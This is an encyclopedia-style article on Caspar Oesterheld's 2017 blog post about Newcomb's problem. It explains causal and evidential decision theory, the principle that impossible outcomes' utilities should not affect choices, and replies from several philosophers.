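# Caspar Oesterheld's "Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes" (2017)

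## Newcomb's problem and the dispute the post addresses

*Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* is a blog post that Caspar Oesterheld published on 17 January 2017. It is about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The puzzle involves a predictor and two boxes, and philosophers have disagreed about it since 1969. Oesterheld claims that how good or bad an outcome would be should not affect a choice if that outcome cannot occur.

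Oesterheld published the post on his blog, "The Universe from an Intentional Stance". In 2017 he was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The Center aims to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale and lists the post among its research.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to wide attention in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor with a very good record forecast the agent's choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this, and nothing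 it does now can change what is in the boxes.

Decision theorists describe such a situation with a small vocabulary. An act is something the agent can choose, here one-boxing or two-boxing. A state is the part of the situation that the agent does not choose, here the content of the opaque box. One act together with one state makes an outcome, and the agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. If we let each dollar count for one unit of utility, Newcomb's problem has four outcomes:

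| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box is empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers compare the payoffs within each column of the table. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state, and it seems plain that nobody should choose a dominated act. One-boxers consider which payoffs people usually get. Because the predictor is nearly always right, people who take one box nearly always get $1,000,000 and people who take both nearly always get $1,000.

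The boxes in Newcomb's problem are fanciful, but its structure is more common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the problem's essential feature is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does not help cause it. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two psychological twins has the same feature. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other is cooperating too.

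### Two ways to weight an outcome

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. By dominance reasoning, the student should not study, because the effort is wasted whether the student is going to pass or fail. This ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The standard remedy is to compare acts by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an act's outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

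Suppose that a student gains 100 units of utility by passing and loses 10 by studying, and that the chance of passing is 90% with study and 30% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the student should study.

Those probabilities were conditional on the act: the chance of passing given that the student studies, and given that the student does not. Evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an act should be judged by how good the outcome can be expected to be, given that the act is performed, uses conditional probabilities throughout. For an act *a*, with *s* ranging over the states, its formula is

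EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the act, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that the two make up.

Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an act should be judged by what it is likely to cause, starts from the observation that one event can be evidence for another without affecting it. A toss that lands heads is evidence that a coin of unknown bias will land heads again, though it does nothing to the next toss. Causal theorists want to leave such purely evidential links out of the calculation. In the version of their theory that David Lewis gave in 1981, they do so by choosing states that the act cannot influence and weighting each by its plain probability:

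EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Passing the exam is not a state of this kind, since studying influences it. The states have to be hypotheses about how the result depends on the act: the student would pass either way (probability 0.3), would pass only with study (0.6), or would fail either way (0.1). The expected value of studying is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, as before. The dominance argument no longer works, because studying is much better in the state where the student would pass only with study. The two theories agree in everyday decisions like this one.

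The causal formula has other versions. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, the state would be *s*". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed that proposal in print, and Brian Skyrms worked out a formula close to Lewis's. The differences do not matter for Newcomb's problem, because the forecast came before the choice, so the probability that the box would be full if the agent were to take both is the probability that it is full.

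### What each theory makes of a 99% predictor

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. By the evidential formula:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. With accuracy *q*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 50.05%.

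The causal formula uses the probability *p* that the opaque box is full, which is the same whatever the agent chooses.

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy affects how much money the agent should expect to get, but not which act is better.

The difference between the theories is easiest to see in an agent who is already almost certain to take both boxes. For that agent, the probability *p* that the opaque box is full is about 0.01, and two-boxing is worth about $11,000 under both the causal and evidential formulas. The theories disagree about the value of one-boxing, which the agent almost certainly won't do. An evidential theorist values it at $990,000, since an agent who took one box would almost certainly find it full. A causal theorist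 values it at about $10,000, since the box is almost certainly empty already and taking one box would not fill it.

### Obvious to both sides

People agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which calculation should guide the choice. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same name, quotes Nozick's report that nearly everyone he asked found the answer perfectly clear, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with each half thinking the other silly. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers for a 2014 paper, and about 55% of respondents took a stand on the problem. Of those, about 40% were one-boxers and 60% two-boxers.

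Oesterheld starts from this deadlock. He writes in the abstract that Newcomb's problem seems fundamental and its solution seems "obvious (to both sides)", yet scholars still disagree about it. He asks how the debate could ever end if scholars can't agree even on the basics. This worry is reasonable. Philosophers often test a theory against a case where the right verdict seems clear, but here each theory implies the verdict its own supporters find clear, so neither side sees the case as evidence against its theory.

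In arguments about the case, each side tends to rely on a notion of opportunity that already assumes its answer. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer, in Spencer's account, that the comparison is unfair because the one-boxers had a full box in front of them and the two-boxers did not. Among people who faced the same contents, those who took both boxes are always $1,000 richer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must hold opportunities equal, but he defines an opportunity by what agents believe while they deliberate. On his definition, something is open to them if their confidence in it varies with what they intend to do. If the predictor is reliable but fallible, everyone then has the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are again richer on average. Spencer objects that, on this definition, we could improve a poor person's opportunities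 by deluding them about their prospects.

Further cases have not settled the dispute either. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, describes a well-known example against each theory. In Smoking Lesion, a brain lesion that some people have from birth causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so by the evidential formula one should abstain, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. In Death in Damascus, Death follows an appointment book written in advance and tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can spend a peaceful last evening in Damascus or flee to Aleppo and arrive exhausted. Staying seems sensible, since Death will probably be wherever you are. By the causal formula, however, fleeing looks better the more confident you are that you will stay, and staying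 looks better the more confident you are that you will flee, so there is no stable answer. Kocurek, a causal theorist himself, notes that philosophers dispute whether either example is a real problem for the theory it is used against. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and certain cases of Ahmed's to support EDT, and concludes that a new theory is needed to get all of them right.

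### Oesterheld's other writings of 2017

Oesterheld returned to the dispute several times that year. In May, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* asked whether the two sides accept the same conditional probabilities. Oesterheld had always assumed that once an agent has said "both boxes", but has not yet seen the contents, a causal theorist would bet at long odds that the opaque box is empty. He had come to suspect, however, that some of the disagreement rests on a tacit belief that the conditional probabilities in the problem are wrong. One of his examples is the charge that an evidential theorist should avoid doctors, because people who visit doctors are more likely to be ill. He thinks that in any realistic version the correlation disappears once we take into account everything the patient already knows, and that this may be why people call the visit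 obviously sensible.

If he is right, some intuitions about Newcomb-like cases are really about different cases, which is one more reason not to rely on them. But this cannot fully explain why people take both boxes, because specialists who do so generally accept the predictor's accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes a causal theorist who considers one-boxing irrational but grants that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made. That position makes sense only if the theorist expects the predictor to notice the disposition.

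In June, Oesterheld (2017) tried to catalogue the alternatives to CDT and EDT, including obscure and unpublished ones, in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*. In September, he and Johannes Treutlein, a colleague at the institute, collected the existing opinion polls in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*. According to a reader's summary, professional philosophers leaned towards two-boxing, especially specialists in decision theory. Most other groups were closer to an even split but tended towards one-boxing, and readers of the discussion site LessWrong favoured it by a very large majority. Expertise was thus associated with two-boxing, but a poll cannot show whether experts understand the problem better or have learned to see it in a particular way.

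Oesterheld later continued the argument against CDT in an academic journal. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT loses money in expectation, then extends it to a series of choices that together guarantee the agent a loss.

### Arguing from a principle

The January post instead starts from a general principle and applies it to Newcomb's problem. This lets people assess the principle in ordinary decisions, where they have no side to defend. If a two-boxer accepts it there but it conflicts with two-boxing, they have to give something up or explain why the principle fails in Newcomb's problem. Either response gives the two sides something to argue about beyond their opposite intuitions.

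Nozick's own presentation shows how hard it is to find such a principle. He offered the problem as a clash between two principles that had both seemed uncontroversial, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. The exam example shows that dominance holds only when the states are independent of the acts. Both sides can accept this restriction and still disagree about which kind of independence it requires. As the course text *Evidential and Causal Decision* explains, requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring causal independence leads to CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the content of the box is causally independent of the choice but probabilistically tied to it, so dominance favours two-boxing under the causal restriction and does not apply under the probabilistic one.

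The word "impossible" creates a similar risk for Oesterheld's principle. If the predictor cannot err, nobody will ever get $1,001,000, and a one-boxer will call that outcome impossible. A two-boxer may reply that the million could be in the opaque box and that the agent is free to take both boxes. If the principle works only on the one-boxer's reading of "impossible", it may only restate the one-boxer's intuition in general terms.

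## The principle and the argument against causal decision theory

The irrelevance principle is that a choice should not depend on the utilities of impossible outcomes. On the simplest reading, an outcome is impossible if the agent knows that its act and state cannot occur together. The precise principle is that if two decision problems have the same acts and states, the agent has the same beliefs in both, and only the utilities of impossible outcomes differ, then the same acts are rational in both.

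The abstract of Oesterheld's post describes the deadlock over Newcomb's problem but does not contain the argument. The version below is a reconstruction that the principle supports, and its premises and payoffs may differ from Oesterheld's.

### Why ordinary expected utility obeys the principle

Suppose a bet on a fair six-sided die pays $12 for a six and $1,000 for a seven. Its expected payoff is (1/6) × 12 + 0 × 1,000 = $2. If the bookmaker raised the prize for a seven to $1,000,000, or turned it into a fine, the bet would still be worth $2, because any finite number multiplied by zero is zero. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree that a gambler who paid more for the bet after hearing about the bigger prize would be making an obvious mistake.

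In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses part of the outcome, and the evidential and causal formulas can give the same outcome different weights. EDT weights an outcome by P(*s* | *a*), the probability that the act and the state occur together divided by the probability of the act. If they cannot occur together, the weight is zero and the outcome's utility has no effect on the calculation, as with the seven.

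This works only if the agent gives the act a nonzero probability, since conditioning on it would otherwise mean dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that an evidential agent who is already certain of taking both boxes cannot evaluate one-boxing, and so takes both whatever the payoffs. The argument below therefore concerns agents who have not ruled out either act.

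CDT weights an outcome by P(*s*), the unconditional probability of the state. An agent facing a perfect predictor may think it 50% likely that the opaque box is empty. Taking only that box and finding it empty is impossible, but CDT still gives that outcome a weight of 0.5, so its utility affects the expected utility of taking only the opaque box.

### The argument with a perfect predictor

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

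1. If two decision problems differ only in the utilities of impossible outcomes, the same acts are rational in both.
2. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it is impossible to take one box and find it empty, and impossible to take both and find the opaque box full.
3. Changing the utilities of those two outcomes alone can reverse the choice that CDT recommends.
4. Therefore, CDT recommends an irrational choice in at least one version of the problem.

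Causal theorists can dispute what "impossible" means in the second premise, but the third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the host adds two rules. Anyone who takes only the opaque box and finds it empty receives $2,000. Anyone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full must give all the money back. The host and the agent both know that neither case will ever occur.

| Outcome | Can it occur? | Original payoff | Changed payoff |
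|---|---|---|---|
| One box, and it is full | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, opaque box empty | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box, and it is empty | No | $0 | $2,000 |
| Both boxes, opaque box full | No | $1,001,000 | $0 |

If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, the causal formula gives these values in the changed game:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*) = 998,000*p* + 2,000
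- Two-boxing: 0 × *p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 − 1,000*p*

One-boxing is now better by 999,000*p* + 1,000, which is positive for every *p*, whereas two-boxing was better by $1,000 in the original game. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes in the original game and one box in the changed game, whatever it believes about the contents. Since the predictor foresees each choice, the agent wins $1,000 in the original game and $1,000,000 in the changed one, even though the host never applies either new rule. Under the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 in both games.

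The example changes both payoffs so that the reversal does not depend on *p*. The causal agent would switch to one-boxing only if *p* were below 50% under the compensation rule alone, or above about 0.1% under the repayment rule alone. The sums could be much smaller, though, since compensation and a fine of $1,001 each would together be enough.

If the predictor were right only 99% of the time, the two outcomes would be unlikely but possible, and the principle would not apply. The new rules would then affect an evidential agent's calculation a little too, raising the value of one-boxing from $990,000 to $990,020 and lowering the value of two-boxing from $11,000 to $990. These changes shrink to zero as the predictor's accuracy approaches 100%. For a given *p*, the rules change the causal calculation by the same amount at every level of accuracy.

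### From inconsistency to one-boxing

So far, the argument shows only that CDT is wrong about one of the two games. Two-boxers' own dominance principle, which *Timeless Decision Theory* limits to states that the choice cannot causally affect, helps to identify which one. In the changed game, one-boxing is better whether the opaque box is full or empty, so two-boxers and one-boxers agree that the agent should take one box. If impossible payoffs are irrelevant, the agent should also take one box in the original game. But dominance favours taking both boxes there, so nobody can consistently accept both the irrelevance principle and this causal form of dominance.

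This resembles Nozick's clash between dominance and expected utility, but the one-boxer needs to assume less. The irrelevance principle does not specify how to weigh the possible outcomes, so even someone who judged each act by its worst possible outcome, without weighting outcomes by probability, would obey it. A two-boxer therefore cannot answer the argument just by rejecting EDT.

### A copy in place of the predictor

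The same argument works in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. Both get 2 units of utility if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Since the agents must make the same choice, neither will get 3 or 0.

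If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, then under the causal formula cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. Changing the impossible 3 to 1 and the impossible 0 to 2 makes cooperation worth 2 and defection worth 1, whatever the copy does, so the causal agent cooperates. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 2 and defection is worth 1 in both cases, so the agent cooperates each time.

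The copy also makes it easier to see why the mismatched outcomes cannot occur. Two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must give the same output, whereas in Newcomb's problem we stipulate that the predictor is perfect. Two years before Oesterheld's post, Soares and Fallenstein had criticised causal reasoning on the ground that it neglects logical constraints that are not causal.

### "Impossible interventions"

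In October 2017, nine months after the post, Yudkowsky and Soares gave a similar diagnosis under the heading "Impossible Interventions". They use a version of CDT based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate an act, the agent fixes that act in a model of the world, updates everything the act causes, and leaves the rest unchanged. The forecast came before the choice, so it stays the same.

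Oesterheld imagines an agent called Carl who follows causal decision theory. Carl has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box, he says he would have left with nothing, because he imagines that box still empty. He is therefore imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the scenario that Carl imagines. The irrelevance principle instead concerns whether the payoff in that scenario affects his choice, which we can check by changing the payoff, without agreeing on the right way to imagine a different choice.

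They also show how such scenarios can lead Carl to reject a very good offer. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death perfectly predicts where Carl will go, and Carl values survival at $1,000,000. Someone offers him a truly random coin for $1. Letting the coin choose his city would raise his chance of surviving from zero to 50%, because even Death cannot predict how it will land.

Carl nevertheless refuses the coin, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that Death will be in Damascus, he calculates a 60% chance of surviving in Aleppo. One of the two cities always seems to offer him at least a 50% chance of survival, so he sees no benefit in the coin. But that apparent chance comes entirely from outcomes in which he and Death are in different cities, and those outcomes are impossible without the coin.

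A related problem arises without a predictor in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), which concerns agents deciding whether to endorse a deterministic theory such as Newtonian physics. On the standard account of counterfactuals, if determinism is true, the laws of nature would be different if the agent acted differently. An agent who follows CDT should then deny Newtonian physics, however confident it is that the theory is true. The paper attributes this result to the standard account of counterfactuals rather than to CDT itself. One of its two proposed repairs adds impossible worlds to that account.

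### Does functional decision theory also evaluate impossibilities?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. If the predictor is perfect, the agent expects the opaque box to be full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. It never uses the payoffs of the two impossible outcomes, so it takes one box in both the original game and the changed game.

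However, FDT involves a different kind of impossibility. A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the function in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences like this. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph of what depends on the function's output. They think that working out how to build such graphs from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

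Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is". Whales are by nature mammals, so presumably they could not have been fish. On the orthodox view all counterpossibles are true, including the claim that whales would behave just as they do now if they were fish. Counterpossibles would then be useless for choosing between acts, because "if the function output 'two boxes', the agent would get a million" would be true whether the sentence ended with "a million" or "nothing".

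Soares and Fallenstein show how this can cause errors in a formal procedure that evaluates acts by searching for proofs of what would follow from them. They apply the procedure to an algorithm that always outputs "Low". The payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The procedure can prove that the algorithm never outputs Medium. Since anything follows from a falsehood, it can also prove that if the algorithm outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. If it evaluates Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the best act. The error does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory.

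FDT thus has a serious unsolved problem, but it differs from the one that the irrelevance principle raises for CDT. A deliberating agent does not know which output its function will give, so as far as it knows, it may still perform any of the acts. But it already knows that its act cannot differ from a perfect forecast. The payoffs for a mismatch affect a causal agent's choice but not a functional agent's.

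A forum post called *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* makes a similar case against two-boxing, marking the two mismatched outcomes "not possible" in its payoff table. One response is that decision theory has to consider impossible things. A rational pedestrian will never walk into traffic they can see, but they have a good reason not to because of what would happen if they did. The irrelevance principle can allow for this, but only if it excludes particular combinations of act and state rather than whole acts that the agent is sure not to choose.

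### Oesterheld's comment of 2023

Oesterheld was still sympathetic to this line of criticism six years later. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which he wrote with MacAskill, Vallinder and two others, argues that an altruist who is uncertain between CDT and EDT should act in accordance with EDT, even if they think CDT is considerably more likely to be correct. One example is a Newcomb problem with doses of a cure in place of money. The agent can get at most ten doses, because getting eleven would require a wrong forecast and the predictor is perfect.

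In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why anyone should discuss worlds that have zero probability. Oesterheld replied in May 2023 that he agreed if the reader meant that CDT makes no sense because it considers such worlds, including the one with eleven doses. He added that the paper assumes people will want to hedge between CDT and EDT because the issue is contentious. The reader answered that they were objecting to any argument that depends on rejecting the terms of a hypothetical case, which they thought EDT sometimes does too.

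## What "impossible" means, and how causal theorists can reply

The irrelevance principle counts against CDT only if the outcomes in dispute are impossible in a sense that makes them irrelevant. There are at least three candidates:

- On a factual reading, an outcome is impossible if it will not in fact happen.
- On an evidential reading, it is impossible if its state has zero probability given the act.
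- On a causal reading, it is impossible if the agent is certain that the act would not bring it about.

### Certain not to jump

Suppose a hiker at the edge of a cliff wants to live and is certain not to jump. The hiker stays put because jumping would be fatal. But on the factual reading, the utility of death by jumping should make no difference to the choice, because that death will not happen. The same problem arises in every decision, since the outcomes of rejected acts never happen, and an agent who ignored them all would have nothing to compare with the outcome of the chosen act.

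In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines someone who can take either $1 or $100 and hears from a trustworthy oracle that they will take the $1. He thinks they should still take the $100, because an outcome can be known without being inevitable.

The evidential reading gives the right result at the cliff, because death is very likely given a jump. It has to use the probability of death given a jump, not the probability that the hiker jumps and dies. That second probability is zero for anyone certain not to jump, so using it would bring back the problem with the factual reading. CDT violates the principle on the evidential reading in the earlier game with changed payoffs, because a mismatch with a perfect predictor has zero probability given either act.

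On the causal reading, CDT obeys the principle. The agent doesn't know whether the opaque box is full. If it is, taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. A causal theorist can therefore call this outcome possible while being certain it will not occur. If the agent were certain the box was empty, CDT would give the outcome no weight.

Even this depends on how a causal theorist works out what an act would cause. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent can bet on a fair coin, gaining $100 on heads and losing $50 on tails, and an oracle has revealed that the coin will land tails. On a version of CDT that uses the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth $25 and the agent should take it. Gallow argues that we should hold the result fixed when we ask what betting would do, because the bet has no effect on how the coin lands. On that version of CDT, the bet is worth −$50 and the agent should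 refuse it.

EDT obeys the principle on both the evidential and the causal readings, at least for acts that the agent has not ruled out. If an agent is certain that the box is empty, it must also be certain of this given either act. The evidential reading therefore excludes every outcome that the causal reading excludes, and the dispute is about the outcomes that only the evidential reading excludes.

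### Does the argument beg the question?

A causal theorist can object that the evidential reading assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. EDT ignores an outcome if it has zero probability given the act, but CDT was designed to avoid relying on probabilities conditional on the act.

A case from Gallow isolates the disagreement. An agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which hold the same amount of money. Each holds $100 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it forecast Righty. The agent is certain that the forecast is right. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10. CDT values them equally, because neither choice affects the contents. A CDT agent who is 90% sure of taking Lefty would value both at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = $91, even though it is certain to get only $10 if it takes Righty. For Righty, $90 of that $91 comes from the outcome in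 which the agent takes Righty and finds $100, which has zero probability.

Gallow accepts this result. He asks us to imagine watching a friend choose while we can see inside both boxes. Whatever we see, the boxes are equally good, so if the friend followed EDT and paid $90 to take Lefty, they would be wasting money. In his view, Lefty seems better because the agent controls what it is reasonable to believe about the money, and we mistake this for control over the money itself. By the same test, the friend should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is perfect, because an onlooker would always see that taking both gets $1,000 more.

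A one-boxer can answer that the onlooker never sees anyone get that extra money by acting against the prediction. Anyone who sees $100 in each box can already infer that the friend will take Lefty. Gallow would agree, but he thinks people can have the power to do something they are certain not to do. When Death has perfectly predicted your destination, you are sure to meet him, yet you could have gone to the other city and lived.

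These considerations do not settle whether the evidential reading is right. But the argument begs the question only if people who don't already favour one-boxing have no reason to accept that reading. So the best reply to the circularity charge is to find a case in which two-boxers also want to ignore impossible outcomes.

### Betting against the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed constructed such cases using determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In the version Kment discusses, an agent who is certain of determinism must either raise an arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that the arm stays down.

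| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 (cannot occur) | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 (cannot occur) |

The agent is certain to lose $1 by raising the arm and certain to win $1 by keeping it down. But P is about the past and the laws, which the agent cannot affect, so CDT uses the same probability *p* for it when evaluating both acts. This makes raising the arm worth 11*p* − 1 and keeping it down worth 11*p* − 10. CDT recommends raising the arm because it counts the two payoffs that cannot occur.

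Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, agree with Ahmed that this is a mistake, although they defend two-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem with a 99% predictor. They propose "selective" CDT, in which the agent first sets aside any combination of act and state that it knows would break the laws of nature. For each act, the agent then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to 1 and applies the causal formula. In Ahmed's case, this makes raising the arm worth −$1 and keeping it down worth $1.

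Their own example is Simone, who can bet on a proposition about the past that she considers 99% likely. She would win a car worth $10,000 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. But she also knows that if the proposition is true, the laws determine that she will not bet. The bet is worth about $9,900 under ordinary CDT but −$10 under selective CDT, because losing is the only result of betting that is consistent with the laws.

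Sandgren and Williamson ignore these outcomes because it is futile to try to bring about something that would break the laws, not because the outcomes have zero probability given the act. Ignoring them for the latter reason, they say, would be "ad hoc evidentialism". The distinction matters when the predictor is perfect. If the agent knows that the laws guarantee a match, only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 outcomes remain, and selective CDT recommends one-boxing. If the agent is certain of a match for some other reason, such as trust in an oracle, Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether the mismatched outcomes count. They had hoped their theory could support two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, but Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

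Other causal theorists, including Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, have replied that the agent in cases like Ahmed's has no real decision to make, so CDT cannot give bad advice about it. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case that has three acts and three possible states. Each state rules out a different act and leaves a choice between the other two. One act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out, but pays nothing in the other states. The other two acts pay $10 whenever they are available. An agent who follows CDT and is confident of being in the state with the $100 prize would choose the act with that prize and be certain to get nothing. CDT therefore seems to give bad advice even when the agent has a real choice.

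Kment's theory mixes CDT and EDT. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act by assuming that the facts beyond its causal influence allow the act. This gives the same result as EDT if the agent is certain that those facts determine what it will do, and the same result as CDT if it is certain that they don't. If it is unsure, an act's value is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. Outcomes that conflict with facts beyond the agent's influence therefore never count.

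Kment recommends one-boxing when those facts guarantee both a correct forecast and the contents of the boxes. In his view, an agent certain that the forecast is correct should still take both boxes if it is also certain that nothing determined its choice. He thinks an agent certain of determinism should take one box even if the predictor were right only 99% of the time.

Kment also argues that selective CDT does not exclude enough. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising the arm guarantees that P is false, so it wins only with heads, a 40% chance. Keeping the arm down guarantees that P is true, so it wins with tails, a 60% chance. By Kment's calculation, selective CDT still favours raising the arm. Winning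 and losing are both lawful results of each act, so the theory excludes neither and still counts wins that would require P to be true while the arm is up. The irrelevance principle would have the same problem if we described outcomes only by their payoffs. To avoid it, the principle must exclude an impossible combination of act and state even if the agent could get the same payoff in another way.

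Adam Elga gave a proof of the conflict. His agent is confident of a set of deterministic laws and faces both a simple bet for or against those laws and a Newcomb problem in which the laws replace the predictor. Elga assumes that combinations that break the laws get zero probability even when a causal theorist supposes that the agent performs an act. He then shows that no single set of probabilities supports both betting on the laws and taking the dominant act in the Newcomb problem, however small that act's bonus.

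In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies on behalf of CDT that the agent need not have the same probabilities in both problems. Learning which prizes are on offer can change what the agent expects to do, and therefore what it should believe about the past.

Ahmed's bet is good evidence that the evidential reading does more than restate one-boxing. But it does not establish that reading, because two-boxers can explain the case by appealing to the laws of nature or to facts the agent cannot influence. On that explanation, a perfect predictor counts against two-boxing only if its accuracy has the right kind of source.

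### Predictors that make mistakes

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, every outcome in Newcomb's problem has a nonzero probability given the act, so the irrelevance principle does not apply. Someone could accept the principle, take one box when the predictor is perfect, and take both boxes otherwise. EDT, by contrast, favours one-boxing whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

To extend the argument to fallible predictors, a one-boxer needs a premise about continuity. Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that give different advice for a predictor that is certain to be right and one that is almost certain to be. He thought that such a tiny difference could not affect what an agent ought to do. A more plausible premise is that a tiny change in accuracy cannot reverse the right choice when one act is much better than the other. The premise needs this condition because under EDT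 the right choice does reverse at an accuracy of 50.05%, where the two acts are equally good.

Two-boxers can use the continuity premise too. One-boxers argue from a perfect predictor to one that is 99.99% accurate, but two-boxers can argue in the other direction. The premise implies that we should treat the two cases alike, but not which one we should judge first. It also doesn't imply the 50.05% threshold, since a theory could recommend one-boxing only above 95% and still treat a perfect predictor and a 99.99% predictor alike.

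Ahmed has a more direct argument, which Sandgren and Williamson discuss. We can think of a 99% predictor as a lottery with a 99% chance of facing a predictor who is certainly right and a 1% chance of facing one who is certainly wrong. If we ignore the impossible outcomes in each case, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values that EDT assigns.

Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal theorist cannot divide up the possibilities in this way, because the causal formula requires states that the act does not influence. Whether the predictor is right depends partly on the act. For example, if the opaque box is full, taking one box would make the forecast right and taking both would make it wrong.

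There is also a case for treating certainty as special, because a drop from complete certainty to near certainty can mark the difference between an outcome that cannot happen and one that can. Sandgren and Williamson consider a strict rule on which an agent should ignore an outcome only if the agent is certain that it would break the laws. They also consider requiring only high confidence, or knowledge. A high-confidence rule avoids the jump at certainty but creates another at its threshold, although they suggest that the threshold could be vague.

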